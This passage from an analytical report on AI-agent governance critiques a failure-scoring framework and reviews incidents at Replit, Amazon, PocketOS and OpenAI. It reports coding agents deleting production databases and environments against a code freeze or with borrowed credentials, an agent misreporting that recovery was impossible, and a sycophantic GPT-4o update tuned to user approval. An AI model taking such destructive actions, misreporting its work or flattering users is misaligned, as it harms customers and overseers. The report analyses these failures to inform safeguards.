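| 0 | No trigger would fire | Nobody has the authority to limit the harm | No clear owner |
| 1 | A trigger fires late or indirectly | Someone can limit the harm partly or by hand | The teams can work out the owner between them |
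| 2 | A trigger fires on the failure itself | Someone can stop the harm directly | One obvious owner |

The three scores add up to a total between 0 and 6. Iyer classifies 0 to 2 as Low, 3 or 4 as Medium, and 5 or 6 as High.

Friday's double refunds are a good test of the method. Finance found them on its daily list after the money had gone, so detection scores 1. The engineer on call could withdraw the agent's access at once, and the support manager clearly owned the outcome, so containment and escalation score 2 each. The total of 5 is High, yet the retailer refunded 140 customers twice. The method gives points for having a way to detect a failure, but doesn't measure the 18 hours that detection took or the $8,400 it cost.

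Verification doesn't affect the scores. Detection depends on triggers and monitoring, containment on authority, and escalation on ownership. If the payments team had tested its release properly, there would have been no incident, but the retailer would still have scored 5.

### Twenty ways to fail

Iyer compares three kinds of team: conventional ("pure software engineering"), mixed ("hybrid") and agent-based ("AI-native"). They differ on seven dimensions, including how far the software acts on its own, whether an agent determines what data it reaches, how clearly the team has defined owners and escalation triggers, and how changes happen. People Iyer consulted early on also raised the cost of running agents and the spread of unapproved tools, which Iyer regards as a separate matter that might become an eighth dimension.

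The 20 failure scenarios fall into six clusters:

- **Security:** planted text makes an agent act, or the agent exceeds its authority or uses a tool it shouldn't.
- **Privacy:** personal data goes to an outside model, nobody can trace the data behind a decision, or someone can reconstruct protected facts from the agent's outputs.
- **Autonomy:** an agent does something irreversible outside its remit, gains authority partway through a run, or causes harm through an action chain in which each call is permitted.
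- **Change:** a supplier makes a silent change, a tool stops matching its contract, or a reworded instruction affects many parts of the agent's work.
- **Ownership:** nobody answers for an incident, the teams can't locate its cause, or nobody has the right to roll back.
- **Boundary:** one team's variable output goes into another team's software, which expects something fixed.

To show that such failures happen, Iyer cites real incidents, including the Air Canada chatbot and a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's database.

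Iyer presents the boundary cluster as the main novelty and gives it five scenarios. In the first, an agent reports that it is 73% confident, and the receiving software treats that as a definite yes. In the second, small variations grow as they pass through several systems, until one system gets a value it can't handle. In the third, a silent change makes the agent's output more variable. In the fourth, the sending team rolls back its model after the receiving team has updated records and sent messages, and nobody is in charge of reconciliation. In the fifth, both teams look at an incident and find nothing wrong on their own side.

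Much depends on how the receiver handles variation in its inputs. Some software assumes there is none, and some was written before anyone considered the question. Iyer calls a receiver "variance-aware" if it expects variation and can deal with it, for example by sending unusual values to a person.

### An update that leaves the average alone

Iyer works through one boundary scenario, F3, in full. A model update leaves the agent's average output unchanged but makes individual outputs vary more. The outputs keep the same form, so nobody notifies the receiving team, and that team's software begins to fail occasionally. Finding the cause takes weeks because the failures look like an ordinary bug in that software.

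Suppose the retailer's clerks used to refund exactly half the price of a damaged item. Finance wrote its ledger software to reject partial refunds above 75% of the price, because it assumed these were typing errors. The agent now chooses the amount. For a $60 item, it refunds $30 on average, with a standard deviation of $5, so finance's $45 cutoff is three standard deviations above the average. If the amounts are normally distributed, about 0.13% exceed the cutoff. With 200 such refunds a day, the ledger rejects about one every four days.

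Then the model changes and the standard deviation doubles to $10. The average is still $30, but the cutoff is now only 1.5 standard deviations above that. About 6.7% of the refunds exceed the cutoff, or 13 a day. These customers receive their money, but the ledger has no record of it.

Iyer scores F3 as follows when the receiver expects fixed inputs:

- **Detection, 0.** The sending team's triggers check whether outputs stay within declared limits, and they do. The receiving team's monitoring sees values of the right type.
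- **Containment, 1.** The sending team can roll back its model, but only after a person has found the cause.
- **Escalation, 0.** The sending team sees no fault, and the receiving team sees an odd input that it doesn't own.

The total is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, the lowest score Iyer reports for any scenario. If the receiver expects variation, its checks reveal the wider spread indirectly, and the receiving team is responsible for checking inputs. Detection and escalation then each rise to 1, so the total is 3, or Medium.

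The 0 for detection is debatable. Under Iyer's rules, a general error signal that shows a symptom but not its cause scores 1, and the rejected ledger entries look like such a signal. Scoring detection as 1 would raise the total to 2, which is still Low.

### Software that expects fixed outputs

There is decent evidence that averages hide such changes. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3% of those questions and reliably better on 11.3%. A company whose work resembled the 8.3% would have got worse results after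 upgrading, even though the average rose.

In the same experiment, the newer model's answers would have caused trouble for strict receiving software but almost none for tolerant software. Xu and Wu marked the same answers with a strict program and with one that ignored superficial differences in format. The strict score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tolerant score fell by 0.04. The experiment tested single questions, not agents at work, but many agents' outputs go into programs that are at least as strict.

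A small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* found cruder mismatches after model changes. One version of Anthropic's Claude wrapped its results in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript when the test required Python. A database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change as the cause, but ordinary variation between runs could explain a single failure just as well.

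*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications and found that 26 had a defect in which the model's output format didn't suit the software that used it. The applications date from May 2024, so the proportion may be different now. The mismatch still occurs because ordinary components usually need one exact format, and a language model can produce many.

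The most worrying receivers hide the problem. For *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), two coders read a sample of the code changes that moved applications off models their suppliers had retired. In 14 of 180 genuine cases (8%), the old model had failed silently because the application turned the error into normal-looking output, such as an empty result or an apologetic chat message. One application for identifying dogs answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An engineer watching for crashes would have missed these failures.

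Iyer calls the boundary cluster "previously unarticulated", which is too strong. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, listed "undeclared consumers" among the risks of machine learning. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) defines these as systems that silently use a model's output. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) showed that improving one model can make a larger system worse, even after engineers retrain every model that depends on it. Iyer's more careful claim, that nobody had treated such failures as a separate organisational category, is more plausible because the earlier work is mostly about how systems interact, while Iyer asks who should answer for the result.

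### Robodebt

Iyer's real-world example of a boundary failure is Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person couldn't prove that their report was right, the government demanded money.

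Someone might have earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and lived on benefits for the other half, honestly reporting no income. The $26,000 of income on their tax record would be correct, but the system would average it to $1,000 a fortnight across the whole year and treat the person as having hidden half their earnings. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

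Robodebt resembles Iyer's boundary failures in that one organisation's system gave another organisation's figure a meaning it never had. In other ways it is a poor example. The averaging was simple arithmetic that gave the same answer every time. The tax figure didn't drift either, and the system was wrong from its first day.

Part of the government already knew what a monitor at the boundary would have reported, so a lack of detection was not the problem either. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that the social services department had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The judge in 2021 had thought a "stuff up" more likely than a conspiracy, but the Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues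 preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

Robodebt is a better example of how long reconciliation can take. The government stopped the system in 2019 and promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. It then agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who chose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the system stopped.

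### Results for the three kinds of team

Iyer wrote a program that applies the scoring rules to each kind of team. Each scenario that applies to a team produces one cell.

| Kind of team | Cells scored | Median total | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent-based | 15 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Iyer gives more weight to the poorly covered cells, which appear only in agent-based teams, than to the gradual fall in the median. The agent-based team does worst on the ownership scenarios, where its median is Low. In the boundary scenarios, its median is High if the receiver expects inputs to vary, and Low if the receiver expects fixed inputs or nobody has thought about variation.

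The three medians are hard to compare because they describe different sets of failures. The conventional team's 4.5 is the midpoint between a 4 and a 5, and it comes from only four cells. The agent-based team's 3 comes from 15 cells, many of which cover failures that the conventional team can't have.

Iyer defends the choice of scenarios on the grounds that a conventional team has no agent that could take an irreversible action on its own, so it shouldn't be marked down for being unprepared for one. When Iyer scores every team on every scenario, the conventional team gets the most Low cells, an absurd result. The defence is sound, but it limits the conclusion. Most of the difference between the teams comes from agents creating new failures, and a smaller part from the same failures being harder to handle.

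It is fairer to compare the teams on the clusters they share. All three have Medium coverage of security and High coverage of privacy. Coverage of ownership falls from Medium in mixed teams to Low in agent-based teams, and coverage of change falls from High to Medium. So coverage still declines somewhat when the failures that only agents can cause are excluded, although each of these clusters has at most three scenarios.

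The paper also gives two different counts of poorly covered, or Low, cells for the agent-based team. The table above has 5 Low cells, 7 Medium and 3 High. Elsewhere, Iyer converts a conventional team into an agent-based one, one dimension at a time, and the number of Low cells rises from 0 to 15. If both counts cover the same 15 cells, they contradict each other.

The two counts probably cover different cells. The first five clusters contain 15 scenarios, so the table seems to leave out the boundary cluster. If the boundary cluster's five scenarios all score Low for both kinds of unprepared receiver, they add 10 Low cells to the table's 5, which makes 15. Iyer doesn't reconcile the two counts, though, so quoting the rise from 0 to 15 as an extension of the table would be unjustified.

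### How much depends on missing owners

Iyer anticipates the objection that the program merely returns what its author put in, and tests this in several ways. The conventional and agent-based teams each have six listed capabilities, so the agent-based team's worse result isn't due to a shorter list. Moving the upper limit of the Low band to 3 or 4 leaves the agent-based team with the most Low cells. Moving it to 1 removes the difference, because no cell in the comparison scores that low.

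Iyer then changed the scenarios' requirements at random, 2,000 times at each of several rates from 5% to 40%. The finding that poor coverage is concentrated in agent-based teams held in at least 99% of trials. The ranking of conventional teams above mixed teams held in only 86% of trials at the lowest rate, and Iyer describes it as nearly a tie.

The most informative test concerns Iyer's premise that nobody in an agent-based team owns the tool contracts, the action chains or the team boundaries. When Iyer kept this premise fixed and varied everything else about the teams, the main finding held in about 89% of trials. Giving the agent-based team an owner for each of the three, with no new triggers, monitoring or authority, removed all five Low cells.

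This test is unusually transparent because it identifies the one assumption that could overturn the result. That dependence also makes the result close to a definition. Iyer assumes that agent-based teams lack certain owners and finds that they score badly on ownership. Random variation cannot establish whether real teams lack those owners.

Iyer offers some support from practice, including a panel of three senior engineering managers. They recognised the items in 90 of 94 ratings, including 57 of the 59 ratings of failure scenarios. But a manager could recognise a scenario because it seemed plausible, even if she had never seen it happen, and her team may well have an owner for such a failure. Iyer presents the panel as evidence that managers understand the framework, and says a separate study would be needed to show how teams behave.

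Kim provides indirect evidence from a related area, model retirement. An estimated 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, which suggests that in many projects nobody was responsible for following the supplier's notices. Short notice is part of the explanation, though, since only 13% of moves were late when OpenAI gave a year's warning for one of its services. The projects were also public code on GitHub, where many have no engineering manager.

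A manager can check the premise for her own team in an afternoon. At the retailer, the payments manager is responsible for the refund tool's contract, and the support manager is responsible for wrong refunds, which should include those caused by action chains. But nobody is responsible for whether the agent's refunds are compatible with the ledger software, because support owns the refunds and finance owns the ledger.

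If the retailer fills that gap by naming a boundary owner, F3's escalation score rises from 0 to 2 and its total becomes 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, or Medium. The failure then no longer counts as poorly covered under Iyer's method, even though, by the same scoring, nobody can detect it. The ledger still rejects 13 refunds a day, and the new owner learns of this no sooner than anyone else.

The problem comes from adding the scores, which lets a clear owner make up for a missing alarm. Iyer says that the scores only rank arrangements and that the steps between them needn't be equal, but adding them treats a point for ownership as worth the same as a point for detection. It is safer to keep the three scores separate and treat any 0 as a gap.

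Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, apply much the same test of knowledge, authority and time to each decision. If nobody passes it, there is a "responsibility vacuum", even if somebody signed off on the decision. The retailer's new boundary owner would have the authority but not the knowledge, so by this standard F3 would still have no real owner.

Their main example is human approval by reviewers as rushed as the clerk with 18 seconds for each refund. They argue that adding automated checks makes such approval worse, because busy reviewers look at the green ticks instead of the work. They predict this from assumptions about how people use their time and offer no measurements. Their remedy is to make people responsible for batches of decisions or for the whole system, which is roughly what the support manager already does.

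### An owner, a trigger and an authority for each part

Iyer finds gaps in five parts of the system, called surfaces. For each surface, Iyer recommends that a team have an owner, a trigger that warns the owner, and the authority to act.

| Surface | Owner | Trigger | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool contract | Someone for each tool, or for the register of tools | The tool does something its contract doesn't declare | Disable the tool, fix its version or block the call |
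| Action chain | The owner of the agent or its workflow | The recorded sequence of actions has an effect outside the agent's remit | Stop the run and isolate the workflow |
| Team boundary | Someone whom the sending and receiving teams name together | The spread or form of the outputs changes, or confidence falls outside the expected range | Correct both teams' records and coordinate a rollback |
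| Model version | A model owner | Output quality drifts | Roll back the model after assessing the effect on receivers |
| Silent changes | Someone responsible for noticing changes | A detector finds a change in the model, instructions, tools or stored memory | Freeze the system or hold releases |

The tool-contract row would have helped the retailer on Friday. A program that compared the refund tool's replies with its contract could have blocked the tool at the first "pending" reply, before any customer received a second payment.

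The boundary trigger also takes little work when the output is a number. If the values follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a standard deviation estimated from *n* values is roughly the standard deviation divided by √(2*n*). With 200 refunds and a standard deviation of $5, that is 5/√400, or $0.25, so a rise to $10 would be unmistakable within a day. F3 is therefore hard to detect mainly because teams tend to watch averages and limits, and few think to watch the spread.

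A wider spread doesn't reveal which refunds are wrong, and that is much harder to find out. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs that a new model would get a question wrong that the old one got right, and found none that worked best everywhere. A model's low confidence in its answer was the best sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text helped more often. They tested small models whose inner workings anyone can inspect, but a company that rents its model usually can't get all of these measurements.

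Freezing the system whenever a detector reports a change would be too drastic for most teams, because every false alarm from the nightly tests would stop refunds. A team can wait for a repeat test to confirm the change before freezing the system, unless the agent is already causing harm.

The most effective change in Iyer's analysis is designing the receiver to handle variation. All three managers on the panel agreed that this would help, but two said they "do not see it happening". One likely obstacle is that the receiving team would have to rewrite software that worked well until another team started using an agent. The sending team can often solve the problem on its own side with less work. For example, the support team could have a clerk approve any partial refund above 75% of the price before paying it, and tell finance in advance about the approved ones.

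## Case reports: agents that damaged production systems, and what employers changed

Iyer's method starts from assumptions about how a team is organized. Incident reports show how some companies were organized when something broke, and what they changed afterwards. Four cases have enough detail to learn from: one at the software company Replit, two at Amazon, and one at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. All four involve AI tools that engineers use to write or run software. The retailer's engineers may well use such a tool to maintain the refund agent, and it could do more damage than the refund agent.

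None of these reports is neutral, because they come from customers with a grievance, anonymous employees, and companies that sell the agents.

### A code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent part of July 2025 building an application by chatting with Replit's agent, and posted about it on X as he went. The agent could write and run code and send commands directly to the application's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and repeated the order in capital letters. But Replit's product did not enforce the freeze, which existed only as text in the conversation.

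During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It didn't wait for Lemkin's approval, so he had no chance to stop the deletion and later discovered it himself.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the model's explanation was that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a plausible account of its own behaviour whether or not the account is true. The model's output also ruled out a rollback, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. An on-call engineer in his position should test the backups and ignore the agent's output about them.

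Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data (data in the live system). He called this unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit then began limiting the agent's permissions instead of relying on instructions. It started separating development databases from live ones automatically, and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but can't change anything.

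Lemkin and Masad agree on the central fact, so this is the best-established of the four cases. They also agree that Replit was at fault. Masad accepted that Replit had built a product in which an experiment could reach real records, and he didn't argue that Lemkin should have kept them out of it.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Cost Explorer shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in one region in mainland China after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon accepts these facts. The other details come mostly from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026) and from Amazon's replies. The article relied on four people familiar with the matter and several other employees.

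By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

According to the four sources, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which means removing the setup the service runs in and rebuilding it. It isn't clear who first noticed the interruption, but it was probably Amazon's own staff or monitoring, because the company received no customer enquiries about it. The engineers could presumably have stopped the agent, but a senior employee told the Financial Times that they had let it resolve the issue "without intervention".

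The newspaper's sources say the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls it "brief" and stresses that it affected one service in one of 39 regions. In a statement that PC Gamer quotes, the company blamed "user (AWS employee) error". It then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff more training.

Amazon denies that AI caused the outage, but its new rule gives some support to the anonymous account. The company would have had little reason to add mandatory peer review if a second person had already checked the engineer's access.

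Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about which part of Amazon had a second incident. Three employees said an earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### What "user error" implies about ownership

On Amazon's explanation, the outage was a failure of access control, so whoever granted the role or was supposed to review it should answer for it. That may not be the engineer who ran Kiro. If the permissions were broader than the engineer expected, the engineer didn't know enough to own the risk. The phrase "user error" doesn't distinguish the engineer from whoever was responsible for the role, and it can lead readers to blame the engineer, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

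If the agent's choice caused the outage, the team that builds Kiro also has to account for it, because a customer's copy might make the same choice. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a motive to reject that explanation. The employees may have had their own motives for blaming Kiro, since Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and some of them doubted that the tools were much use.

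Both explanations can be true, since the role allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment, but most would probably have tried something less drastic first, so Amazon's argument is less convincing about the agent's choice.

Eric Brandwine, a security engineer and vice-president at Amazon Security, described a similar pattern in an interview with The Register, which Hembree (2026) relays in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*. He described agents that are told to upgrade a database and become fixated on deleting and recreating it. He said that explaining to an agent why an action would cause an outage worked much better than simply forbidding it, though Hembree gives no figures. If agents are prone to fixating on deletion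 in this way, it is hard to accept Amazon's claim that the AI's involvement in December was a "coincidence".

Amazon's account also doesn't explain why Kiro's requests for authorisation failed to prevent the deletion. Broad permissions explain only why the deletion succeeded. Perhaps the engineer approved it without thinking, or someone had switched the requests off. These failures might have different owners, but outsiders can't tell which one occurred because Amazon's post-incident review is internal.

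In the same interview, Brandwine gave a clearer rule, which he calls "accountability end to end". A person who deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, even if nobody approves the individual steps. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named person. Hembree points out that Amazon sells agents, so it benefits if customers stop insisting on human approval.

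The separate identity is probably the more useful half of this arrangement, because it allows an agent much narrower permissions than it would have if it borrowed its operator's identity and could do whatever the operator can. Brandwine's rule about responsibility is simple, but it can be unfair to an engineer whose agent does damage through a role someone else misconfigured. In the retailer's arrangement, one person would answer for the outage overall and another for the role.

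Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Nobody outside the company can check this, because it depends on what share of all changes involve those tools, which reports of individual outages don't include. Suppose AI tools played a part in two out of ten outages. If they also played a part in half of all changes, a change made with AI would be a quarter as likely to cause an outage as one made without it. If they played a part in only 5% of changes, it would be nearly five times as likely.

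They also give little idea of the relative damage. The worst AWS outage of that period, in October 2025, lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

### Amazon's shop in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The worst, on 5 March, stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices for nearly six hours. Amazon publicly blamed a faulty software deployment.

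Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026) quotes the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" over several months with a "high blast radius". The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of AI for which the company hadn't fully established safeguards. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes beforehand. The reference may have been deleted because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

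Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool didn't need permission to change anything, since the engineer made the change. The engineer could have ignored the advice but had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Amazon called this a "user error" too, but added that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. This explanation is fuller than the one for December because it allows that someone other than the engineer may be at fault. The owner of the systems that let the error spread bears some responsibility, and so does whoever should have kept the wiki up to date, though wiki pages rarely have an owner. Engineers can often tell that a wiki page is old when they read it themselves, but not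 when they get only the agent's conclusion.

NDTV repeats figures for two of the outages from internal documents obtained by Business Insider. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers, so this may be the incident with the wiki. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process. If the figures are right, the larger loss came from breaking an existing rule, and there is no clear evidence that AI was involved.

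### What the new rule was

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

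The documents NDTV describes contain a different rule. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 of the most important retail systems had to have two people review any code change, record the change in an approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called these measures "controlled friction" and described them as temporary.

Amazon's denial is compatible with the documents because a rule that covers every change to a critical system isn't a rule about AI. Amazon could have had that rule and truthfully denied having an AI rule. Most likely the 90-day reset was real, and the sign-off requirement was either a proposal that never took effect or a misunderstanding of the note. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* (2026) reports both the reset and Amazon's denial. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*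 presents extra senior review as something Amazon did and recommends it to other businesses. Managers who follow that advice may think they are copying Amazon, but Amazon says it has no such rule.

The reset is also the better of the two rules. A company with a rule about AI-assisted changes has to decide what counts as one. It isn't obvious whether that includes a change an engineer types himself after reading an agent's advice, and engineers in a hurry would have a reason to say it doesn't. The reset avoids this problem because everyone can tell whether a change affects the checkout page. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would also have done nothing to prevent the 5 March incident, unless AI played an unreported part in it.

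A sign-off requirement also makes the senior engineer who approves a change partly responsible for it. IBM has warned that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* (2026). Experiments can test whether second reviewers catch enough errors to justify their role.

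### What became of the reset

If the reset ran for 90 days, it ended in June. There seems to be no public account of whether it ended then, whether Amazon extended it, or whether it prevented any outages. Brandwine argued in his June interview that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do it badly.

In October, engineering leaders sent Amazon's engineers a memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The leaders urge engineers to learn to use AI and apply it as soon as possible. They call measures such as AI adoption and code output "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and prefer to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. This moves away from counting how many developers use AI each week, although the leaders add that these measures still correlate well with good results. Terkowitz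 works in the retail business that had the March outages.

Even a quiet summer wouldn't show that the reset worked. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the site has one severe incident a week on average and that incidents are independent. The number in any week then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of four or more is

1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019

A given week has about a 2% chance of being that bad, so the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 63%. The following week would probably be much better whatever the managers did. Companies tend to introduce new rules after unusually bad weeks, so new rules tend to look effective.

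Treadwell's note described a trend going back months, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, and engineers told the Financial Times that their units had more urgent incidents each day as a result. The newspaper reports that Amazon disputes this. Amazon could have tested whether the reset helped by introducing it on a random half of the 335 systems and comparing them with the rest.

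### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described his company's data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion. PocketOS's customers, mostly car rental firms, use its software for reservations, payments and keeping track of vehicles.

Crane was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) notes that PocketOS hadn't realised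 it could also delete live data.

The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so a single command deleted both. The command required no confirmation, and the deletion took about nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it, whatever their authority.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports about 30 hours of chaos at the company. Crane and Railway both say the data has since been restored. Their agreement is good evidence that the loss was temporary, because Crane had been publicly blaming Railway and had no reason to flatter it.

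Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that he thinks promotes AI safety faster than it delivers it. Railway is most at fault, since a token for managing web addresses shouldn't be able to erase a customer's data. But PocketOS left the token in a file that the agent could read. A company that gives an agent access to a folder should assume the agent has every password in it.

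Crane also published what he calls the agent's written confession, but The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. The log of the agent's commands is much better evidence of what it did.

The post had more than 6.8 million views within five days. Published cases are mostly sudden and spectacular because an agent that wipes out a company's data in nine seconds makes a better story than one that pays $180 for an $18 mug. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody posts about the thousands of runs in which an agent fixed the credentials and deleted nothing.

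### Permissions, approval, backups and stopping power

| Case | Permissions | Second approval | Recovery | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent could change the live database | None; the freeze was only an instruction | A rollback worked | Not in time |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | The engineer's role was too broad, and employees say the agent shared it | None, according to employees | 13 hours, according to anonymous sources | Probably, but the engineers let it work alone |
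| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | An AI tool gave advice, and an engineer acted on it | The change on 5 March skipped formal approval, according to internal documents | Nearly six hours on 5 March | The engineer could have ignored the advice |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for web addresses could delete live data | None | The deletion took the volume's backups too; the data later came back | No |

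At Replit, AWS and PocketOS, the agent could do things that its task didn't require. This is the most useful finding because a manager can fix the problem without understanding why a model chooses one action over another. She can list what each agent can delete, pay or send, including through any password it can find, and remove any access the job doesn't need. In the March outages, however, no permission setting would have stopped an engineer from believing bad advice. The only real defence was a check on the change itself.

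Kiro's default setting shows why a second approval has to come from someone other than the operator. The operator who receives the agent's request has usually just asked it to solve the problem and wants it solved, while a colleague is less invested in the answer. After December, Amazon introduced peer review for *access*, but this only checks whether an engineer should be able to reach a system, so reviewers wouldn't necessarily see the deletion before it happened.

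Backups helped only if the agent couldn't reach them. The retailer could test this by having its lead engineer log in to a test system with the coding agent's credentials and try to delete last night's backup. A restored database is also missing everything that happened after the backup. A rental firm that handed out cars while the software was down would still have had to enter those rentals later, and repairing Amazon's website didn't recover its lost orders. None of the reports describes who did this work, which is called reconciliation.

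Containment authority helps much less in these cases than it did with the retailer's double refunds, which went out a few at a time. At PocketOS, one command did all the damage. Managers therefore need to separate actions that do harm gradually from actions that can do it all at once, because the right to stop an agent is useless against the second kind unless something slows the agent down.

A delay is often the easiest way to do that. If deleted data stays recoverable for a few days, or a large payment waits an hour before it is sent, somebody has time to notice and intervene. Even the one-hour hold that led to the retailer's double refunds gave the payments team time to stop the last few.

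## AI developers' own incident reports

Customers, journalists and anonymous employees supplied most of the details about Replit, Amazon and PocketOS. Organisations that build or test AI models have also published accounts of their own failures. These accounts include details that outsiders rarely learn, such as when the first warning came and why staff didn't act on it. In some cases, a company had to reverse an update that had passed its release checks. In others, models under test reached the systems of people not involved in the test.

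### OpenAI's overly agreeable update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people, by flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. By Sunday, staff could see the problem clearly from early usage and user feedback. They edited the model's instructions that night to limit the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

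OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is fairly frank about the decision to release the update, which is more instructive than the quick recovery. Automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But some expert testers had talked to the model and thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update based on the favourable results and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

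OpenAI gave the numbers too much weight. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's live comparisons also included such ratings among their measures. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The retailer could easily make the same mistake, since customers would highly rate an agent that refunds $180 for an $18 mug.

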